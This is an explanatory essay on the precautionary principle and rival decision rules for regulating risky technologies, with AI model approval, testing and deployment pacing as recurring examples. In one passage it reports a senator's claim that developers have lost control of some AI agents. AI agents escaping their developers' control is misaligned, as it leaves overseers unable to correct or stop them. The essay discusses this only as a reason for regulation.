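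The strictest versions forbid an activity until someone shows that it is harmless. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel gives the example of a rule banning any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. A developer could hardly ever satisfy this rule, because no test can show that harm is impossible.

| Wording | Trigger | Requirement | Burden of proof |
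|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Do not delay cost-effective protection for lack of full certainty | Not stated, so usually on those who want protection |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Threat of any harm to health or the environment | Take precautionary measures | On those who want the activity |
| Ban until shown harmless | Possibility of serious harm | Stop the activity | On the developer, who must establish safety |

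The United States Congress is now considering where to put this burden for AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give developers a duty of care and let the government block models it considers unsafe. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would shift more of the burden to developers. It would require them to submit the most powerful models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A full approval requirement would go further by keeping each model off the market until its developer satisfied officials that it was safe.

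The burden of proof matters most when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that a model is dangerous. If they can block it only when danger is more likely than not, the developer can release it. If the developer must first convince them that the model is at least 95 percent likely to be safe, it stays off the market. Under these invented standards, the burden of proof decides the outcome whenever the chance of danger is between 5 and 50 percent. How precautionary an approval requirement is therefore depends on its standard of proof, though even a lenient standard delays release while officials review the model.

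Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues for legislation because developers have lost control of some AI agents and the technology is advancing faster than AI companies expected. He favours a law requiring independent monitors inside these companies. He also expects AI to bring great scientific benefits, which a slow approval process would delay.

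### When both choices are dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the strongest precautionary principles are incoherent. Regulations also carry risks, so a principle that forbids risky activities also forbids many of the regulations it calls for. In the earlier example, licensing driverless taxis now could cause 500 extra deaths if the software has a hidden fault. But if the city waits five years, human drivers will kill 500 people in the meantime. Both choices threaten human health, so under a strict principle the city may neither license the taxis nor wait.

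Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they tend to focus on one threat at a time. A campaigner who pictures a robot taxi running someone over may not think of the drunk driver it would have replaced.

The Rio wording avoids the contradiction, but in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) calls it theoretically "nothing but a truism", because no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before recommending cost-effective protection. Steel uses the term "dilemma objection" for the combined charge that precautionary principles are either trivial or irrational.

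The weak wording of the principle may be more useful than its critics suggest. Even an obvious principle can be worth writing down if people often break it, and officials do sometimes treat uncertainty as a reason to leave a harm out of their analysis. The Environmental Protection Agency did this when it stopped putting a dollar value on cleaner air.

Steel considers several quick answers to Sunstein and rejects them. One is to ignore threats for which the evidence is too thin, but the contradiction returns if there is enough evidence for both the technology's dangers and the regulation's side effects. Another, from the philosopher Per Sandin, is to judge a precaution only against the danger at issue. Giving antibiotics before surgery would then count as a precaution against infection, whatever its effect on antibiotic resistance. Steel sees no justification for ignoring resistance when deciding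 how doctors should prescribe antibiotics.

A third answer is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If a regulation hurts people, the government has caused that harm, whereas its duty to protect them from a toxic chemical is a duty to prevent harm. The distinction therefore may not favour regulation, even though a company that sells the chemical causes harm.

### Gardiner's four conditions

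The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a much narrower principle. He would judge options by their worst outcomes, as maximin does, but only under conditions that make this reasonable. In Steel's summary, there are four:

- Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes.
- The precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little.
- Every alternative might lead to catastrophe.

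Harsanyi's example of the New Yorker who refuses a safe flight to a better job is no objection to this version, because she knows a crash is unlikely and she would lose a lot by staying at home.

Suppose a factory has only two solvents to choose from. The first might destroy the ozone layer, and nobody has any idea how likely that is. The second is certainly harmless but costs $1 million more. All four conditions hold, and the factory should obviously buy the second solvent.

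However, almost any other rule gives the same advice. If the loss of the ozone layer would cost $10 trillion, an expected-value maximiser would buy the harmless solvent as long as the chance of disaster was above one in 10 million. Minimising the largest regret also favours it. Steel therefore objects that Gardiner's cases do not show which rule to follow when the conditions do not hold. Sunstein similarly complains that real environmental policy involves hard trade-offs, which a principle for cheap and certain protection does not help with.

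Requiring approval for AI models fails at least two of Gardiner's conditions. Officials could approve a dangerous model by mistake, and a long delay could lead to many deaths if the model would have sped up medical research. Gardiner's principle is consistent, but it gives very little guidance on the technologies people argue over most.

### Steel's rule against paralysis

Steel's own principle covers more cases. It starts with a restriction on governments' decision rules, which he calls the "meta-precautionary principle". Scientific uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious environmental threats, so governments should avoid any rule that can keep them from acting because of it. For example, a government that bans a chemical only after proving that a ban's benefits exceed its costs may wait decades for the proof.

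Officials choose a policy by specifying how strong the evidence must be, how bad the harm must be and what precaution to take. Under one version, they would replace an activity with a feasible alternative if there is some scientific evidence that it will cause irreversible harm. They may need different versions for different problems.

The precaution must also be proportionate to the threat. Steel divides proportionality into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that officials should prefer cheaper precautions among those that pass the consistency test.

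Steel answers Sunstein with a consistency requirement, under which a version of the precautionary principle cannot justify a precaution that it also recommends against. In his main example, climate change counts as a catastrophe because it could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, which he does not consider catastrophic. A principle that calls for protection against catastrophes can therefore recommend the tax without also recommending against it. If no version could consistently recommend a preemptive war, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the principle could not justify that war.

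This answer works, but it leaves some decisions unresolved. Any version of the principle that treats hundreds of deaths as unacceptable rules out both licensing the driverless taxis and waiting, so the city would need another method to choose between them.

For AI, the principle's recommendation depends heavily on how much evidence of harm it requires. If a bare possibility is enough, the principle counts against both AI and a ban on it. AI might cause human extinction, but so might a ban, since humanity might then lack the tools to stop a pandemic. Requiring some scientific evidence could rule out one of these threats and allow a consistent recommendation. Officials could get very different policies by specifying the principle differently, and Steel's instruction to consider the context gives them a lot of freedom to do so.

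The reviewer of Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Steel never makes clear what counts as a catastrophe, or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. This gap is serious because the carbon tax would no longer pass the consistency test if losing 3.5 percent of world output counted as an economic catastrophe.

### Peterson's first result

Sunstein objects that a precautionary principle can contradict itself, whereas the philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that such principles conflict with other principles that sensible decision-makers accept. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends Peterson's results to cases in which people cannot compare every probability or every outcome. Defenders of precaution had hoped these results would not apply to such cases.

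The first result concerns a rule with two clauses. If one of two options is more likely to cause a catastrophe, reject it. If they are equally likely to do so, both are acceptable. Consider two technologies, with invented figures:

| | Kills a billion people | Kills a million people | Kills nobody | Total chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 3% | 2% | 95% | 5% | 30.02 million |
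| Technology B | 2% | 3% | 95% | 5% | 20.03 million |

The rule treats the two technologies as tied, since each has a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. But B is plainly better.

Peterson expresses this with a principle he calls covariance. If an option has a worse outcome in a likelier state of the world and a better outcome in a less likely one, swapping the two outcomes improves the option. Technology A causes a billion deaths in a state with a 3 percent probability and a million deaths in another with a 2 percent probability. Swapping these outcomes turns A into B, so by covariance only B is acceptable. The precautionary rule allows either, so the two principles contradict each other.

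Stewart's proof requires only that the regulator know that the first state is more likely than the second and that a million deaths are better than a billion. She does not need exact probabilities or a complete ranking of her options, and her preferences do not even have to be transitive. Appealing to uncertainty or to values that are hard to compare therefore does not avoid the contradiction.

Dropping the second clause avoids it. Stewart acknowledges in a footnote that defenders of precaution may want to do this and break ties on other grounds. The regulator could then choose B because its catastrophes are likely to be smaller.

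This repair is reasonable, but it deals only with exact ties. If A's chance of killing a million people falls from 2 to 1.9 percent, its total chance of catastrophe falls to 4.9 percent. The regulator must now choose A, although A's expected death toll is still about 10 million higher than B's. A good precautionary rule needs to account for how bad catastrophes are even when their probabilities differ.

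### Small differences in risk

Peterson's second result uses a more modest precautionary rule, which avoids the first problem by comparing equally bad catastrophes. If two options could each cause such a catastrophe, and its probability is not negligible, the regulator should reject the option that makes it more likely, provided the difference is large enough.

Stefánsson shows that this leads to trouble if ordinary benefits can ever make up for a higher risk of catastrophe. He thinks most people accept such trade-offs. They support AI research, for instance, because it might reduce traffic deaths and improve medical diagnosis, even though it plausibly makes an AI catastrophe more likely.

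Suppose a regulator ignores differences of less than one percentage point in the chance of catastrophe and is choosing how strictly to test AI models:

| Testing policy | Chance of catastrophe | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.0% | $100 billion |
| Standard | 1.4% | $120 billion |
| Light | 1.8% | $140 billion |
| Minimal | 2.2% | $160 billion |

Standard testing is better than strict testing, because the extra risk is too small to count and the benefits are larger. Light testing is better than standard testing for the same reason, and minimal testing is better than light. If "better than" is transitive, minimal testing must be better than strict testing. But the difference in risk between those two is 1.2 points, which does count, so the rule ranks strict testing higher and the regulator's preferences form a cycle.

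Stefánsson proves more generally that the rule is incompatible with transitivity whenever some increases in catastrophic risk are worth accepting and larger ones can add up to an unacceptable difference. A safety policy based on the rule could then depend on which pair of options officials compare first, which few people would want.

The regulator could instead reject any option whose chance of catastrophe exceeds a fixed limit. This rule keeps preferences transitive, but it conflicts with what Stefánsson calls Sub-alternative Dominance. In his example, someone who prefers living in Boston to Miami in every season should prefer living in Boston all year, unless the seasons affect one another. Similarly, if an agency should approve each of several products, it should approve all of them, provided they do not interact.

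A risk limit violates this principle because small risks add up, as with the 20,000 chemicals discussed earlier. If the limit is 1 percent, five AI services that each carry an independent 0.3 percent risk of catastrophe are acceptable alone but together exceed the limit.

The agency could stay within the limit by keeping a running total. It would then approve the first three services, with a combined risk of about 0.9 percent, and reject the fourth even if it was the most valuable. To choose the best three, the agency would have to know about every application it will ever receive. Stefánsson considers this the main practical drawback of the threshold version, because a regulator could no longer safely divide a large problem into smaller ones.

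An expected-value calculation does not have this particular problem. If each of five independent products has benefits greater than its expected harm, the same is true of all five together, as long as the benefits and harms simply add up.

### Boyer-Kassem's replies

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but disputes three of his assumptions. The first is that decision-makers can list every possible outcome. Many of the cases that made precaution popular were surprises, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Because Peterson's theorem assumes known outcomes, it does not show that precaution is inconsistent when nobody knows what might happen.

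Stefánsson concedes that his theorems do not model this kind of ignorance. But he argues that a general precautionary principle should also work in simpler cases, where regulators know the possible outcomes, and that it needs to change if it leads to bad decisions there. Stewart adds that the outcomes in his proofs can be vague and provisional.

Boyer-Kassem's second objection is to the assumption that additional ordinary benefits can compensate for a higher chance of catastrophe. He thinks the point of separating catastrophes from other harms is to reject such trade-offs, and that Peterson's theorem therefore merely combines the principle with its opposite. Steel argues more narrowly that with only rough categories such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence", nobody can say what benefit would exactly offset an increase in danger.

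Stefánsson answers Steel by requiring only that some benefit at least make up for the danger, not match it exactly. Stewart weakens the assumption further. His version of Peterson's second theorem assumes only that a regulator may accept a significantly higher chance of catastrophe in a single case. The proof is then very short, because the precautionary rule never allows this.

This supports Boyer-Kassem's complaint that the conflict is direct. The theorem shows that people who believe in precaution cannot allow even one such exception, not that they are confused. Stefánsson thinks a rule that strict is too implausible to take seriously.

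The third objection is that Peterson's rule compares only the most likely catastrophe under each option. Boyer-Kassem imagines two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. In numerical terms, the first method would kill the repair team in eight different situations, each with a probability of about 3 percent, and the second would kill them in one situation, with a probability of 10 percent. The first method is more dangerous, at 24 percent in total, but engineers following the rule would choose it because 3 percent is less than 10. If they described the eight situations as one, they would choose the second method instead.

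Stefánsson replies that situations with the same results should count as one, and that Peterson's rule should apply only when each option has a single possible catastrophe. This saves the theorem but makes it apply to fewer cases. In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) maintains that he can answer all the objections, while Boyer-Kassem (2017) still defends them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*.

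### Putting catastrophe first

Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches accept the strict position that Stefánsson finds implausible and turn it into a precise rule. They measure each outcome twice. The first utility, *u*₁, is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. The second, *u*₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. As Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, explains, the regulator should choose B over A if

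$$EU_1(B)>EU_1(A),\quad\text{or if}\quad EU_1(B)=EU_1(A)\ \text{and}\ EU_2(B)>EU_2(A).$$

Here *EU*₁ and *EU*₂ are the expected values of the two utilities. Under this rule, the best option is the one with the lowest chance of catastrophe, and ordinary benefits matter only to break ties. Economists call such utilities lexical because the rule ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then by the second.

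In the model, a regulator facing two dangerous options picks the less dangerous one, which answers Sunstein's objection. The regulator's preferences are transitive and violate only one axiom of expected-utility theory, continuity.

The rule could either forbid or require building AI. If extinction is the catastrophe, no increase in economic growth can justify adding even a trillionth to its probability, whereas Jones's model allowed some risk in exchange for faster growth. But if AI would add two percentage points to the risk of extinction and remove three points of extinction risk from pandemics, the rule would require people to build it, even if it made everyone alive much poorer.

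Stefánsson objects that the rule gives tiny differences enormous importance. Suppose a government deciding on a lockdown defines a catastrophe as 10,000 patients needing intensive care. Its advisers agree that without a lockdown there will be at most 9,999, and the economic gains from staying open seem worth it. Then an unreliable expert predicts 10,000. Under the rule, if there is any chance that he is right, no economic gain can justify keeping the country open.

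A vague boundary brings back the circular ranking, though it seems more sensible than a sharp one. For a large enough gain at each step, the government could accept 5,001 patients instead of 5,000, then 5,002, and so on up to 15,000. If 15,000 is clearly a catastrophe and 5,000 clearly is not, the rule still ranks the first policy above the last. The government could avoid the circle by declaring some choices near the boundary impermissible, but if neither of two available policies is permissible, it cannot act.

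Extinction has a clearer boundary, but its probability causes the same difficulty. Before CERN opened its Large Hadron Collider, the biochemist Otto Rössler argued that it might create a dangerous black hole. If his argument deserved even slight weight, the rule would have required CERN to cancel the experiment regardless of its scientific value. Setting a minimum probability does not solve the problem. If the limit were one in a billion, a second critic could raise the estimate from just below it to just above, and the experiment would again be forbidden whatever its benefits.

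In practice, cancelling an experiment might also affect the chance of extinction, by depriving people of knowledge that could save them. The regulator would then have to compare two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate, a problem much like the one fanaticism causes for expected value.

Bartha and DesRoches defend the model mainly as a faithful description of how precautionary reasoning works in real cases. They also defend it as a practical tool that may lead to better decisions than a full calculation would when nobody can assign reliable probabilities and utilities. Stefánsson agrees that this is possible. The model is easier to defend for a choice between a clear danger and a clear safeguard than for one between two remote dangers.

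Officials also have to decide which outcomes count as catastrophes. Some health authorities have barred men who have sex with men from donating blood because HIV is more common among them. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) ask whether this precaution amounts to discrimination, and develop a broader lexical model that also allows for ethical catastrophes. Ordinary expected utility is a special case of their model.

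Stewart puts trade-offs first instead. His rule keeps only the options that have the highest expected utility at some probability within a given range. Of these, it selects the one whose lowest expected utility across that range is highest. In the earlier example of the drought-resistant crop, each of the three policies was best at some probability between zero and 20 percent, so all three pass the first step. The second step selects the ban.

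The first step can also remove the cautious option. Suppose a patient has one of two infections, and the chance of the first is somewhere between 20 and 80 percent. Two strong drugs are each worth 100 against one infection and nothing against the other, and a mild drug is worth 45 against either. At any probability, one of the strong drugs has an expected value of at least 50, so Stewart's rule discards the mild one. But someone drawn to precaution would probably want the mild drug, because its expected value is 45 at any probability, while either strong drug's could be as low as 20.

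### Precaution as a rule for belief

Peterson thinks precaution can guide beliefs but not decisions. On this reading, a precautionary principle sets the standard of evidence for accepting that a technology is dangerous or safe.

Suppose scientists test 100 pesticides, of which 20 are harmful. Under a strict standard for detecting harm, they identify 10 of the harmful pesticides and wrongly classify one harmless pesticide as harmful. Under a looser standard, they identify 18 and wrongly classify eight. The looser standard therefore catches eight more harmful pesticides but produces seven more false alarms, which is a better result if missing a harmful pesticide does more damage than a false alarm.

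Steel defends this reading with the argument from inductive risk. Scientists can never be completely certain, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. It makes sense to demand more evidence for the safety of a drug than for a claim about quasars.

Critics answer that the argument confuses believing something with acting on it. A scientist can report a 4 percent chance that a crop is harmful and let a regulator decide whether that is too high. Steel accepts that the pursuit of truth must come first, but thinks ethical values can still legitimately influence how scientists do research. He has a point about many everyday choices, such as how long to run a safety test, which scientists must make before they have a probability to report.

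However, building caution into both the probabilities and the decision is risky for someone who uses expected value. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worries that Steel's approach could count the same harm two or three times. Suppose a regulator would normally ban a crop if the chance of serious harm was above 10 percent, and the best estimate is 4 percent. Cautious scientists report 8 percent, and a cautious regulator lowers the limit to 5 percent. Either adjustment alone would leave the crop legal, but together they result in a ban, even though neither the scientists nor the regulator thought that much caution was necessary.

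## When expected-value reasoning itself recommends caution

The regulator in the pesticide-and-crop examples banned a crop once the chance of serious harm was above 10 percent. Someone who maximises expected value can arrive at a limit like that without any precautionary principle, by comparing how bad it would be to restrict a safe technology with how bad it would be to permit a harmful one. If permitting a harmful one would be much worse, the regulator should restrict some technologies that are probably safe. Maximising expected value can also mean waiting when a decision is hard to undo and better evidence is coming.

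### Unequal errors

Let *p* be the chance that a technology is dangerous. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm, and permitting it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed danger. The regulator should therefore restrict it if

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}+C_{\text{missed danger}}}.$$

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally harmful, expected-value reasoning favors caution when the probability of danger is above 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if a missed danger is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as harmful. By this rule, a law that keeps an AI model off the market until it is at least 95 percent likely to be safe makes sense if a missed danger is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm.

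Whether a technology is dangerous enough to restrict depends on the particular restriction, because restrictions differ in how much they give up if the technology is safe and how much harm they prevent if it is not. In the first driverless-car example, confining the cars to city streets was better than full permission once the chance of a fault was above one in six. Delaying the cars for a year would lose 100 lives if the software is sound and save 300 if it is faulty, so a delay is better than full permission only if the chance of a fault is above one in four.

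The formula can also account for Sunstein's point that precautions carry risks of their own. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 99, but the substitute for a banned chemical does 10 units of harm whether or not the original was dangerous. The net harm is then 11 units for a false alarm and 89 for a missed danger, so the threshold rises from 1 percent to 11 percent. Governments faced a similar choice when they phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer. Some of the replacements were toxic to laboratory animals, and many of them warm the climate.

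In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik prefers expected-value reasoning to assuming the worst about anything untested. For example, bleaching paper with chlorine produces dioxin, a very potent carcinogen. If someone invented an equally cheap bleach with different, unstudied by-products, a regulator who assumed the worst would see no reason to switch, even though the new by-products would very probably be less harmful than dioxin.

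### How good the evidence is

Regulators can often run a test before they decide. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how to tell a faint signal from noise, shows when the result is worth waiting for.

Suppose a toxicity test gives every chemical a score. Safe chemicals score 0 on average and dangerous ones score *d*, and individual scores vary around those averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A larger *d* means a better test. The regulator restricts every chemical that scores above a cutoff, and the cutoff with the lowest expected cost is

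$$x^*=\frac{d}{2}+\frac{1}{d}\,\ln\frac{(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}}{p\,C_{\text{missed danger}}}.$$

If the two expected losses are equal, the cutoff lies halfway between the averages. As a missed danger becomes more likely or more harmful, the cutoff falls and the regulator restricts more chemicals.

The middle columns of the table are for a case where 10 percent of chemicals are dangerous and a missed danger causes 99 times as much loss as a false alarm. The expected loss from missed dangers is then 11 times that from false alarms. The last column shows how high this ratio must be before the test stops mattering, meaning that fewer than one safe chemical in 1,000 would score low enough to pass.

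| Quality of test, *d* | Safe chemicals the regulator restricts | Dangerous chemicals it restricts | Ratio at which it can skip the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost all | almost all | 5 |
| 1 | 97% | 99.8% | 36 |
| 2 | 58% | 98.6% | about 3,600 |
| 3 | 24% | 98.9% | almost 1 million |

With the weakest test, the regulator should restrict the chemicals at once, because the ratio of 11 is above the limit of 5. With any of the better tests, it should wait and monitor, because the result could change its decision. The same limits apply when false alarms have the higher expected cost. If that cost were more than 36 times that of missed dangers and *d* were 1, the regulator should permit the chemicals without waiting.

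When the science is weak, immediate action is therefore right more often, whether that means restricting or permitting. If a test is no better than a coin toss, the middle zone where waiting is best disappears, and even a slight difference in expected loss is enough to decide between the two. This partly supports the Rio Declaration's warning against using uncertainty as a reason to delay. However, the calculation covers only a single decision and leaves out what happens while the regulator waits, when either a dangerous product is on sale or a safe one is not.

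### The innovation principle and regulatory sandboxes

European industry groups have campaigned since 2013 for an "innovation principle", under which EU institutions would assess and address how every proposed rule would affect innovation. The campaign is partly a response to precaution. According to the OECD, some critics think the precautionary principle undermines progress because it ignores the benefits lost by giving up new technologies. The European Commission has since adopted its own version of the innovation principle.

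The modest versions of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible. The first requires regulators to count the harm from missed dangers even when the evidence is incomplete, and the second requires them to count the benefits lost through false alarms. Expected-value calculations already include both, so a regulator can use the same rule to restrict one technology immediately, permit another immediately and test a third.

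The principles conflict when someone treats one of the errors as infinitely bad. A ban on everything not yet proven harmless treats missed dangers this way. Some advocates of "permissionless innovation", who would allow new products by default and deal with most problems later, come close to treating false alarms this way. The reconciliation is correct but settles little in practice, because a company and a campaign group can both accept the formula and still disagree completely about how bad each error is.

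Regulatory sandboxes are a practical example of the middle zone. They let a firm try out a product on a limited number of customers for a limited time, usually about six months, while regulators watch. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority popularised the idea in 2016, and by 2020 a World Bank survey had found 73 sandboxes for financial technology in 57 countries. If a faulty lending program would cost borrowers $100 million nationwide, a trial with 1 percent of them would cost only about $1 million. The trial's small scale keeps the loss from a missed danger small enough to risk, and its results improve the evidence for the larger decision.

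That is a good argument for sandboxes in theory, but Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds little empirical evidence that they are good policy. The available studies suggest that sandboxes benefit the firms in them, but do not show whether the resulting products benefit anyone else or how sandboxes have affected regulation as a whole.

Sandboxes are also a poor fit for general-purpose AI. A regulator can list most of the ways a lending program might fail, but not everything people might do with a model that writes software, makes phone calls and acts on the internet. Limiting the number of users does not limit the damage if one of them can copy the model or use it in an attack.

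### Keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop wilderness. A country that leaves a valley wild can still build a dam there in ten years, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. If people will know more about the valley's worth in ten years, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Waiting therefore has extra value, even for someone risk-neutral. Economists call this quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older kind of option value that depends on risk aversion.

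Suppose that deploying a technology now is worth 10 if it is safe and −60 if it is dangerous, and that the probability that it is safe is 0.9. Waiting a few years reduces the benefit from 10 to 8 but may reveal the danger before deployment.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | −60 | 3 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 8 | −60 | 1.2 |
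| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if safe | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Run a trial at a tenth of full scale, then deploy only if safe | 8.2 | −6 | 6.8 |

Deploying now has a positive expected value, so a regulator choosing only between approval and rejection would approve it. But waiting to learn the truth is worth more than twice as much. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes option value from the value of information, which are easy to confuse here. The option value is 6, the amount that learning adds for a regulator who waits. The value of information in the whole decision is only 4.2, because without it the regulator would deploy now, with an expected gain of 3.

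The information does not have to be perfect. If waiting reveals a danger with probability *q* and never causes a false alarm, its expected value is

$$0.9\times 8-0.1\times(1-q)\times 60=1.2+6q,$$

which is more than 3 if *q* is above 30 percent. False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the research would detect 80 percent of dangers, waiting is still better as long as it wrongly condemns fewer than about 42 percent of safe technologies.

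This result depends on irreversibility. If the regulator could withdraw a dangerous technology after a loss of 5 instead of 60, deploying now would be worth 8.5, and waiting would be a mistake. The two choices are equally good if the loss is 18. Waiting is also worse than deploying if researchers can learn about the danger only by using the technology. In that case, the best choice is the small trial.

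Some technologies lose very little of their value if they are delayed. Tomasik gives the example of molecular nanotechnology, which people could use for billions of years if it works but which might cause lasting harm if it goes wrong. He adds that caution can go too far if less careful groups move ahead in the meantime.

The same reasoning sometimes counts against precautions. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for example when it requires equipment with only one use. A country that dismantles its nuclear plants and loses its engineers cannot easily reverse the decision if the plants turn out to have been safe. Companies face similar choices about when to build a factory. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) discusses how the two kinds of decision are related.

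### When better information is a reason for less caution

Many harms build up gradually, and people can choose how much of the damaging activity to allow. In these cases, the prospect of better science may be a reason to restrict the activity less now. If a country expects to know within ten years whether a gas is dangerous, it can emit more of it now and cut back later if it proves dangerous.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models people who consume a possibly toxic good in two periods. The damage in the second period depends on how much has accumulated from both. The paper examines when people should consume less in the first period if they expect to learn more about the good's toxicity before the second.

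Getting better information later has two opposite effects on how much caution is justified now. People can adapt to the facts, so they will be better off on average and have less reason to make sacrifices now. The strength of this effect depends on risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, where *v* is the utility function. But people will also expose themselves to more of the substance if the news is good, which makes their future less predictable, so they may want to protect themselves in advance. The strength of this second effect depends on what economists call prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. For the common utility functions in the table, better information justifies more caution now if and only if *P* > 2*A*.

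| Utility function | Risk aversion, *A* | Prudence, *P* | Effect of expecting better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (η = 0.5) | 0.5/*c* | 1.5/*c* | More caution now |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 1/*c* | 2/*c* | None |
| η = 2 | 2/*c* | 3/*c* | Less caution now |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, −*e*^(−*ac*) | *a* | *a* | Less caution now |

Unless irreversibility provides a reason, the prospect of better science justifies extra caution about an accumulating harm only when η, the curvature of the utility function, is below 1. Most of the values that Jones and other economists use for AI are 1 or higher, so they don't support extra caution on these grounds.

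Gollier and colleagues also add irreversibility by assuming that people cannot remove the substance faster than it decays. In a numerical example with square-root utility, the prospect of fairly informative research cuts first-period consumption from 10 units to 4 if people can remove the substance, and to less than 2 if they cannot. With logarithmic utility, information makes a difference only when the limit on removal matters. With η = 2, the two effects oppose each other, so more information sometimes raises consumption and sometimes lowers it.

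Economists disagree about how much this weakens the argument from option value. Gollier and Treich later concluded that preserving flexibility under uncertainty has a "weak economic basis", because other effects can cancel it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for flexibility holds more widely than people generally recognise, though it can fail if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The disagreement matters most for gradual harms such as carbon emissions. In the deployment example, a risk-neutral regulator makes a single yes-or-no choice, so the simpler argument for waiting applies.

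### Spreading a risky technology slowly

A technology like AI can spread one industry at a time, so society can also choose how fast to adopt it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Even for a risk-neutral planner, the best policy is to start slowly and speed up later.

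The planner becomes more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. In the main example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance that it is still to come falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Sectors in which a disaster would do little damage should adopt the technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows.

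Surprisingly, faster growth in the new technology can justify adopting it more slowly. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, but almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Another is that most of the benefit of fast growth lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it.

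However, the safest sectors should switch sooner when growth is faster. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, they should switch after about 9 years at the higher growth rate and 18 years at the lower one. But after 30 years without a disaster, about 14 percent of all sectors should have switched at the higher rate, compared with 29 percent at the lower one.

If the damage from a disaster is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner. The model also assumes that society learns equally fast however many sectors use the technology. This is doubtful for driverless cars, whose rare faults may show up only after millions of miles. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that learning through use could justify early experiments, and that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

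Left alone, companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm its companies ignore would correct this, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler rule, which they too call a regulatory sandbox. It allows the technology in sectors where a disaster would do little damage and bans it elsewhere until a set date. In their model, some rule of this kind is always better than leaving companies alone.

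### Pacing AI against a deadline

A country competing with a rival may not have decades to wait. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly chance of an AI catastrophe and to limit how late each advance arrives, so that a rival cannot catch up. The answer depends on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

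In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and safety research. The numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. The chance of catastrophe during that period is 75 percent. The regulator allows a delay of 12 months.

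Without safety research, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the danger has to halve almost six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, for a total of 17.2 months. The company has at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as he assumes, no rule would make it possible to keep both promises.

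One policy works if research productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can keep to that schedule with an eighth of that power instead of half and use the rest for safety. At 69 percent productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the services they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, another version of the policy would reduce that loss to 4.1 percent. Gan leaves open whether any policy can keep both promises when productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed level.

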